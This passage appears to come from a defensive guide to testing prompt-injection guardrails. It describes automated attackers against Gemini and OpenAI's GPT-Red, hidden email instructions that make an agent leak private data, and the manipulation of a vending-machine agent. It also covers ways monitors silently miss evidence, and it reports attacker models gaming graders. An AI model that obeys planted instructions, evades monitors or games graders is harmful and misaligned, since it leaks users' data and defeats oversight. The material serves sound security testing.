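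The usefulness of stored attacks also depends on which system people wrote them to beat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A regression set that a team built against a weak guardrail may therefore be too easy for a later, stronger one.

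### Google DeepMind's attackers and defences

The DeepMind scenarios resemble the invoice attack. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which the attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini correctly calls a tool that sends the user's private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations. For each scenario, the researchers generated 2,000 conversations and kept 500 for the final test.

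Google DeepMind tested Gemini with three automated attackers. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes an attack and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the malicious function call. Beam Search adds random fragments of text and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) uses only Gemini's output, and refines the attacks whose results come closest to the intended call.

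In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of test conversations. Building a highly successful attack cost less than $10. TAP generally needed the fewest queries, although it had the least information. Hiding a classifier's scores from users would give attackers less feedback, but it therefore probably wouldn't stop their search for a successful attack.

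The researchers then tested eight defences in one scenario, a calendar invitation designed to obtain a passport number. Four change what Gemini reads by showing it examples of injections, marking the untrusted text, paraphrasing that text, or following it with a warning not to reveal private information. The other four are classifiers. One flags improbable wording, and another has Gemini review its own answer. The remaining two use a separate model to compare Gemini's answer either with the retrieved text or with the user's request.

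In the static test, the attackers built their attacks against Gemini without a defence, and the researchers switched the defence on afterwards. In the adaptive test, the defence was on while the attackers worked.

### The 16 cases out of 24

Shi and colleagues tested three attackers against eight defences and report that the adaptive attack equalled or outperformed the static one in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Their tables show that adaptation raised attack success in 15 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in eight. For the four classifiers alone, there were six increases, one tie and five decreases, which is much weaker evidence that adaptation helps the attacker.

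Counting cases also gives a rise from 0.4% to 3% the same weight as a rise from 18% to 82%. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the table below shows the most successful of the three against each defence.

| Defence | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marking untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
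| Warning | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier for improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini reviews its own answer | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier compares answer with retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier compares answer with user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptation raised the attack success rate against six of the eight defences and lowered it against the other two. An attacker could still use the static attack on those two classifiers, so the decreases don't mean they are safer. Shi and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attackers got poor guidance from the defended system, so their search got stuck. A team that ran only the adaptive test would have recorded a 14.8% success rate against a classifier that the static attack beat 68.2% of the time. Teams should run both tests and use the higher success rate.

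Attacks that Gemini ignored count as failed attacks here, so the classifiers' miss rates may be higher than the attack success rates. In earlier tests, the classifier that compares answers with the retrieved text also wrongly flagged 31.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with the smaller Flash model. The harmless emails were spam, which may have triggered a classifier trained to find harmful content.

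Google next trained Gemini 2.5 to resist automatically generated attacks. Attacks built against Gemini 2.0, replayed in 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time against the old model and 18% of the time against the new one. But when TAP attacked Gemini 2.5 directly, its best attack succeeded in 94.6% of conversations in the calendar scenario. Part of the gap arises because the 18% covers many attacks on five tools, while the 94.6% is for the best attack in one scenario. Still, anyone relying on the replay would have badly overestimated the new model's resistance. Adding the warning reduced TAP's success rate to 6.2%.

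### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

DeepMind's attackers follow search procedures that people designed, whereas OpenAI trained a language model to attack. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier attacker, trained against the browser agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attacker. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

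GPT-Red and several defender models train against each other through self-play. In a typical round, a defender is working on an ordinary task, such as finding a document. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak a key, and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email. It can try drafts on the defender and read the results before it submits a final attack. Automatic checks then reject invalid attacks, which earn no reward. If the attack is valid, the defender continues its task with the attack in place.

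GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. If resistance alone were rewarded, the defender could win every round by refusing to do anything.

The validity checks are just as necessary. In the jailbreak rounds, for instance, OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the harmful content and only asked for a translation. Some attackers still exploited flaws in the tests. One defender had instructions not to use Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation.

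A team that trains an attacker against its own classifier would face the same problem. If the attacker earns a reward for every input that gets through, it can collect the reward by sending harmless text. The team should reward the attacker only when the classifier lets the input through and the attack reaches its goal on a sealed copy of the system.

### Percentages that count different things

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios taken from the public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of this advantage came from practising on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans with a single attack and much better once it could test its drafts.

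The figures for the newer GPT-5.6 are far lower, but they don't count the same thing.

| Result | Target | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for humans | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection |
| About 3.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts at "stronger" injections |
| Below 23% | GPT-5.6 | Attacks selected as GPT-Red's strongest |

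In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions. The 3.8% comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. It probably describes indirect injections in the competition scenarios, since the preprint gives a figure of less than 4% for those. The last figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, which also reports that more than 90% of the same group of attacks worked on an older GPT-5.

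These measures can differ widely. If an attacker makes 50 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and succeeds exactly once in each of 84 scenarios and never in the other 16, it succeeds in 84% of scenarios but in only 84 of 5,000 attempts, or 1.7%. It would therefore be wrong to say that GPT-Red's success rate fell from 84% to 3.8% between the two models.

A fairer comparison uses the competition scenarios with GPT-5.6 as the target. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks, the grader reported one success, which a person found to be a grading error. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to the model, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts.

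Even these results describe one attacker and one setting. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more than 0.05% of the time. But the test on the competition scenarios left out the safeguards around the model, so 3.8% may be too high for the complete product.

### What 100 attempts can do

A success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts an attacker can afford. In an illustrative case, each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

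1 − (1 − 0.01)^n.

This gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. At GPT-5.6's rate of 3.8%, 100 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% at a rate of 0.05%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same payload to a deterministic classifier 100 times is no better than sending it once. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If attacks have a 10% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and never work in the other nine, the average is still 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts in each scenario would succeed in only about 10% of scenarios, not 63%.

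Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt. After 30 attempts, she has a 53% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 26% if the chance had stayed at 1%. Wallace and colleagues tested this with an attacker that they didn't train further. For the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could build on earlier replies than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

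A pipeline should record the attacker's success rate after several fixed numbers of attempts per scenario, such as one, ten and 100, because the later rates can't be calculated from the first. It should also record what the attacker could see after each attempt.

An operator can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets by suspending accounts after repeated blocked attempts. DeepMind's tests assumed no such limits. But these limits do little to stop an attacker from practising on a good copy of the system. GPT-Red did this with an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It tested its messages in a simulation, then used what worked to make the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

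### When the attacker improves and the defence doesn't

Replacing an attacker with a better one can set off an alert even though the guardrail hasn't changed. Under the earlier rule, an alert fires when five or more of 30 fresh payloads are missed. If the old attacker's payloads get through 5% of the time, this rule produces a false alert on about 1.6% of nights. If a new attacker raises the rate to 15%, the alert fires on 48% of nights. The weakness it exposes is real but was already there, so an engineer may spend days looking for a new fault in the guardrail that doesn't exist.

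The reverse error is possible too. In this invented example, a team updates its guardrail and its attacker in the same month.

| Miss rate | June guardrail | July guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| June attacker | 5% | 3% |
| July attacker | 15% | 9% |

The monthly chart would show a rise from 5% to 9%, although the July guardrail is better against both attackers. The team can separate the effect of the new attacker from the effect of the new guardrail only if it has kept the June attacker.

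To track trends, the team should freeze one version of the attacker, along with its instructions, tools, scenarios, judge and number of attempts. The frozen attacker still writes new payloads in response to the current guardrail, so it can find weaknesses that a regression set can't. Its results vary by chance, so the team should run it several times before treating a small difference as a real change. OpenAI applied the same principle when it compared successive GPT models by having GPT-Red attack each one in the same scenarios.

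For discovery, the team should use the strongest attacker it has and replace it when a better one becomes available. The results don't belong on the trend chart, but a new attack family or a severe attack that the team can reproduce still justifies an alert.

A frozen attacker eventually becomes too weak to be a useful measure. If its success rate falls to 0.05%, a run of 1,000 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing. If the rate then doubled, a run would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing. Before retiring the attacker, the team should run it alongside its replacement for a few weeks and start a new line on the chart for the replacement.

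The number of queries an attack needs also affects how often a firm can run it. In the adaptive tests, TAP found its best attack on each defence after 540 to 3,780 queries, but Actor-Critic took 115,260 in one case. A firm could run a small frozen attacker every night and run the long searches only at weekends and for new releases.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker that finds a successful strategy has little incentive to look for others. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training against many defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker had to find each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the others.

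An attacker that keeps using one trick can help with repairs. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that the model is very good at finding exactly which version of an attack works best. But the repetition makes the number of successes misleading. If 190 of an attacker's 200 successes use the same trick, fixing that trick appears to remove 95% of the problem, although the attacker may find another within hours. In one of OpenAI's self-play experiments, an attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered once the attacker found a new one. After a repair, the team should give the attacker its full budget again instead of only retesting the old successes.

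A firm with only one guardrail can still encourage varied attacks. It can stop rewarding an attack family after, say, five confirmed successes, or temporarily block the known trick so that the attacker has to try something else. It should count successes by family as well as by attempt, grouping them the same way it groups its stored payloads.

These measures won't make up for limited training on a technique. GPT-Red had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages, so if it finds no successful attacks in those areas, that is only weak evidence of safety. Reports from human testers are still needed there.

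### Who can use the attacker

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it deploys, so that criminals can't use it. This offers only partial protection, since DeepMind's attackers needed no specially trained model and cost very little to run. But an attacker that a team builds against its own guardrail is more useful to a criminal than a general tool, because the attacker's records show exactly what gets through.

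Only the people who run the tests or repair the guardrail should therefore have access to the attacker, its logs and its successful payloads. An alert in a shared channel can name the attack family and severity and link to a restricted record, without including the payload.

The attacker's access also needs limits. The attacker should normally work on a copy of the system that has invented data, credentials that work only there, and no connection to outside systems. A test on a live system can affect real customers, as the vending-machine test did with one customer's order, so it needs the owner's agreement, a defined set of permitted actions, and someone on hand who can stop the run and undo its effects.

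## When the test passes but the protection has failed

GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's attackers search for inputs that a working defence misses. But a guardrail can also fail when its classifier works correctly, because the attack never reaches the classifier or because nothing acts on the verdict. Liao calls this a monitor-validity failure. The application keeps running and the guardrail stays on, but the evidence doesn't reach the point where the software decides whether to block. A test pipeline can fail similarly, reporting few misses because it has stopped testing.

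### How a guardrail loses its evidence

Suppose the firm with the mail assistant updates its mail software. Before the update, message text and attachment text arrived in a single field, which the prompt-injection detector read. Now the attachment text has its own field. The assistant reads both fields, but the detector still reads only the first. When the invoice with the hidden instruction arrives, the detector reads only the polite covering note and scores it 0.02. No error message appears, because the note is harmless.

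Missing metadata can have the same effect. If the detector checks only mail marked as coming from outside the firm, and an update drops that mark, the detector will skip the invoice. A linked document also goes unchecked if the assistant downloads it after the detector has finished.

### The missing link in NeMo Guardrails

The ignored pattern match in Liao's study occurred in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA. One of its checks can block text that matches a pattern, such as a credit card number, in user inputs, model answers and retrieved documents.

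After the model writes an answer, the toolkit passes the text to this check, which compares it with a list of forbidden patterns. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions*, the check returns a record of whether any pattern matched, the text, and the patterns that matched. The toolkit then needs a short function, called a mapping, to turn the record into a decision.

In the faulty version that Liao tested, the check reported a match, but the toolkit let the answer through. The check had no mapping to specify which results should block an answer, so the toolkit probably applied the fallback rule described in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*. That rule allowed "true", blocked "false" and numbers below 0.5, and allowed everything else. The check returned a record with three entries, which falls under "everything else", so the toolkit would have allowed the answer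 whatever the record contained. The repair added a mapping that blocks the answer when a pattern matches, and the toolkit then blocked the same test text.

A better list of patterns wouldn't have helped, and a direct test of the check would have passed.

NVIDIA has since replaced this design. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* requires built-in checks to return an explicit decision to allow, block or rewrite the text, so the toolkit no longer infers one. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list related changes in version 0.24.0. For example, if the toolkit can't interpret a content-safety model's reply, it now reports a problem instead of counting the check as passed. However, the toolkit still doesn't apply rewrites to answers streamed piece by piece. A test that requests complete answers could therefore show that a check removes card numbers, while customers who receive streamed answers still see them.

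### Eighteen confirmed cases

Liao confirmed 18 monitor-validity failures in 11 project groups and sorted them by the first broken link between the evidence and the decision.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is not attached to the object that the guardrail reads | A policy checker found a forbidden tool call inside a message but discarded it, because only the outer message was marked as pending | 5 |
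| Adapter | A positive result doesn't reach the blocking step | The pattern check in NeMo Guardrails | 5 |
| Authority | The guardrail relies on the wrong one of two records | It reads harmless text while the tool call is in a separate field | 4 |
| Surface | The guardrail doesn't cover a new kind of input or output | It checks text messages but not images or live streams | 4 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement, such as blocking an answer or stopping a tool. In three, it affected the information given to an evaluator or a safety prompt, and in one it affected only monitoring data. Promptfoo, the testing tool with the nightly job, accounts for three of the 18 cases, so a tool for finding weaknesses can also lose evidence.

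To find the cases, Liao searched public code repairs and problem reports, including 195 that matched terms for monitors and failures. Each case had to meet six conditions. The versions before and after the repair had to be identifiable, and evidence had to show that the guardrail was meant to cover this kind of input. Liao needed a test input that gave the same result every time and appeared only in the affected place. The old version had to run its guardrail and still miss the input, and the new version had to correct that miss. Liao excluded crashes and faults that made the old version block everything, since people would notice those.

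The 18 cases show that such failures occur in unrelated projects, but they can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce and included only failures that someone had noticed and published a repair for. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no confirmed case. Liao later searched 300 recently closed proposals for code changes, using rules fixed in advance, and found 27 candidates. One was a confirmed case, 23 were not, and three were still under investigation. Even a much larger search of this kind would measure only how often developers repair these failures, so it couldn't establish how many guardrails have one.

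Nine of the cases involved a protection that the old version was already supposed to provide, eight were gaps in the coverage of newly supported inputs or outputs, and one didn't clearly belong to either group. Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair, not with an earlier working version. Some of these protections may therefore never have worked, so the cases also don't show that updates broke them.

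### Testing the whole path with a canary

Liao's tests use canaries, which are inputs with a known correct outcome. Each test specifies the two software versions, the protection that should apply and where the canary goes. It then checks separately whether the guardrail received the canary and whether the software acted on it.

Where the tester places the attack matters most. If it's in every field, the guardrail may catch it in an old field, which hides the gap in a new one. Checking both stages also matters. In five cases where Liao compared different tests, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault. For NeMo Guardrails and another framework, Haystack, checking that the guardrail had received the evidence wasn't enough either, because the fault came later.

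The firm could test its live mail system with a canary, a random string that no customer would write. It would add a rule that blocks the string, then send the string in an attachment to a test mailbox every ten minutes. The string would do no harm if it got through.

This test finds different faults from replaying stored attacks directly against the detector. If an update makes the detector worse at recognising hidden instructions, the direct replay will show more misses, but the rule will still block the canary. If attachment text stops reaching the detector, the direct replay will give normal results, but the canary will get through. Sending a stored attack along the full path can reveal that either fault exists but can't identify which one, so the firm should compare the results of all three tests.

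Message bodies, attachments and calendar invitations each need their own canary. The firm should also check what arrives in the mailbox, in case content gets through after a flag, as it did at Anthropic. Each test should include a harmless message without the string, which should always arrive. Otherwise a mail server that rejects everything would pass. At least one canary should be an attack that the detector itself reliably catches, because the rule could keep blocking the random string after the detector has been disconnected.

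### Silent failures in one agent system

The checks can also stop working. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent messages through WhatsApp and Discord. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but most of the failures triggered none of them. About 70% of the failures were found because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output.

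The assistant wasn't a security product, but it had scheduled jobs, language models and alarms, as a red-teaming pipeline does. In one incident, 67 checks passed for months without testing anything. Their code was stored under one field name, but the program looked under another, found nothing and ran an empty command. In another incident, the summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that everything was fine. Some diagnostic tools lacked permission to inspect the system and returned empty results, which the software recorded as normal.

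Language models can also mishandle error messages. In one case, a fault put error messages where a model expected news, and the model wrote a convincing report about a crisis at Hugging Face that had never happened. A model that judges attacks could make a less obvious mistake. If it received an error page instead of the chatbot's answer, it would find nothing harmful and could record the attack as failed.

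Wu now tests every new check by breaking the condition it is supposed to protect, confirming that the check fails, and then undoing the change. This practice, which Wu calls sabotage validation, exposed the 67 empty checks when one new check did not fail. It also revealed checks that searched the code for a phrase and matched it in their own instructions.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing audit couldn't have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. The first result is partly due to how the incidents were selected, since a problem the audit caught early would never have become a silent failure. The evidence also comes from one system, whose owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves. The 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. But the empty checks still show why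 a passing result needs proof that the check can fail.

A firm could test its alerts by disconnecting the detector from the blocking step on a copy of its mail system. The copy should use the same alert service as the live system and mark its messages as drills. The test succeeds only if an engineer receives the alert, because a red mark on a dashboard could go unread. Even with monthly tests, a fault in the alerts could go unnoticed for up to a month.

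### Six faults that make a pipeline look healthy

Suppose 20 of the firm's 200 attacks normally get through. Each fault below could make the nightly result look normal or better. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | Misleading reading | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline's login for the mail system expires | 0 misses in 200 | A separate error state and known misses |
| The feed of fresh payloads is empty | 0% missed | A minimum count for each set |
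| 60 attacks time out and count as blocked | 8 misses in 200 | A separate error state |
| A cache returns old verdicts | 20 misses, no changes | The time and classifier version for each verdict |
| The test account has a lower decision threshold | 12 misses in 200 | Known misses and a comparison of settings |
| The alert goes to a closed channel | 20 misses, alert sent | A heartbeat through the alert channel |

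If the login has expired, the mail system rejects every attack before the detector can read it. A pipeline that treats "not delivered" as "blocked" will then record every attack as blocked. The firm can catch this by replaying a few attacks that the detector is known to miss. If these suddenly count as blocked, someone should investigate whether the test has failed or the detector has improved. If the detector has improved, the firm needs new known misses. The harmless messages would also reveal the fault, since the pipeline would count all 1,000 of them as blocked.

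An empty feed produces zero misses from zero payloads, which a poorly written script may display as a 0% miss rate. A minimum payload count for the whole run might not detect this. If the firm normally replays 400 stored payloads and 30 fresh ones, losing all the fresh ones reduces the total by only 7%. The fresh set needs its own minimum, and the dashboard should show "no result" when the count falls below it.

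Timeouts are harder to interpret. In the table, 12 of the 60 attacks that timed out would have got through, so the pipeline reports a miss rate of 4% instead of 10%. With a separate error state, it would report 132 blocks, eight misses and 60 attacks without a verdict. The true miss rate could then be anywhere from 4% to 34%, and the firm would know to repeat the test. The firm also needs to know what the live system does when the detector times out. If the system delivers the mail anyway, an attacker could get through by slowing the detector.

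Length limits can create the same confusion. Uber's guardrail rejects requests above a maximum length before the classifier reads them, and Pal and colleagues report that this affected 2.1% of production traffic. Uber records these rejections separately from detections. If a pipeline counted them as detections, a set of very long attacks could give the classifier a perfect score without testing it.

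A cache stores earlier verdicts so that the classifier doesn't have to judge the same text twice. Because a regression set contains the same payloads every night, the cache returns the old verdicts, and the list of changed verdicts stays empty even if an update has ruined the classifier. The pipeline should bypass the cache, or change a part of the request that the cache uses but the classifier doesn't read. Adding random words to the payload would also avoid the cache, but they could change the verdict.

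A working test may not show whether customers are protected if the test account has different settings from theirs. If the test account uses a decision threshold of 0.70 and customers have 0.80, the detector will block the invoice that scored 0.71 in the test but let it through to a customer. This makes the invoice a useful known miss. The firm should also compare the test account's settings and software version with those of several ordinary accounts. The system may also suspend the test account after repeated attacks, and every later attack will then fail whatever the detector does.

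An alert can fail after everything else has worked. Wu describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours silenced both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A second program logged a warning without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the service was working. Wu concluded that an alert must not depend on the system whose failure it reports. For example, if the firm's mail assistant stops working, a different program has to email the engineer.

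A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence triggers an alarm. After each complete run, the firm's pipeline could send one through the normal alert channel to a separate service. If no heartbeat arrived by 4 a.m., the service would phone the engineer on duty. This would reveal a closed channel or a pipeline that hadn't run. The pipeline should send the heartbeat only after it has enough valid verdicts, because a run with an expired login could otherwise produce one. The separate service can fail too. In Wu's system, a monitoring program stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it, so an independent job now checks the age of the program's last heartbeat.

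### Why a steady block rate proves little

The number of messages flagged in live traffic is an unreliable backup for these tests, because it may not fall when a guardrail breaks. Suppose the firm receives 50,000 harmless messages and 100 attacks a day. On Monday, the detector flags 500 harmless messages and 90 attacks. On Tuesday, after a bad update, it flags 572 harmless messages and 18 attacks. It flags 590 messages on both days, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 82%.

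Pal and colleagues use disagreements between two versions of a guardrail only to find examples worth investigating, since a disagreement is not itself an error. To estimate error rates on live traffic, Uber has a stronger language model judge interactions without access to the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree, along with a sample where they agree. Checking the agreements can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the judge and the guardrail disagree on 200 of 10,000 interactions, and reviewers find that the guardrail was wrong in 60 of them. The reviewers also check one in 20 of the other 9,800 and find two errors. That suggests about 40 errors among the 9,800, for a total of 100, or 1%. Counting every disagreement as an error would give 2%, and ignoring the agreements would give 0.6%. The estimate is still rough, because two errors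 in the sample are compatible with anywhere from about 5 to 145 among the 9,800.

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, Uber's guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. Those rates include requests outside an agent's job as well as attacks.

### Keeping replayed attacks out of production data

Replay can distort the live figures that operators use to spot problems. On a typical night at the firm, the detector flags 180 replayed attacks and ten harmless test messages. If the dashboard adds these to the 590 flags from real mail, the total rises to 780. If the replay pipeline then fails to run, the total drops by 24%, and someone might conclude that attacks have declined.

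In *FIRE*, Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta replays recorded requests to test changes to its recommendation software. Services that receive these requests may count them in dashboards, alerts and decisions about computing capacity unless they are marked as tests. In one case, replayed traffic made an outdated model look as if it were still in use, which delayed its removal.

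The firm can attach a test label to each replayed message and remove those messages from its traffic statistics. The detector shouldn't be able to read the label, because it could then treat test messages differently from real ones. The label should carry a digital signature, so that an attacker can't forge it to hide an attack from the security team. Every program that later handles the message has to preserve the label. Nadgowda and colleagues note that errors become harder to trace to a particular experiment as requests pass through more services, and that a service that records errors by batch may implicate several experiments at once.

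The firm also needs the label to keep test attacks out of training data. If it retrained its detector on attacks found in live mail, unlabelled test messages could enter the training set, and the detector would learn to recognise those specific messages, making later tests unreliable. In a system like Sangfor's, which groups unusual conversations for staff to review, 30 similar replayed attacks could also look like a new threat.

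A separate copy of the system offers stronger protection. Over 90 days, Meta's isolated copies of its ranking services recorded more than 200,000 abnormal shutdowns of worker processes, many of them repeats of the same crash. None directly affected the workers serving users. The copies needed less than 1% of the capacity of the corresponding live services.

Nadgowda and colleagues found that some services were impractical to copy because their data changed constantly or they needed scarce hardware. Meta limits which machines the tests of these services can reach, and monitors stop an experiment automatically if problems persist. Over three months, such monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. They can't prevent sudden damage because they act only after a problem becomes visible.

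Testing a copy of a guardrail can also miss wrong settings in the live system, since the copy may have the right ones. The firm can replay its large attack sets on the copy and send a few labelled canaries through the live system. The canaries add little traffic and test the path that protects customers.
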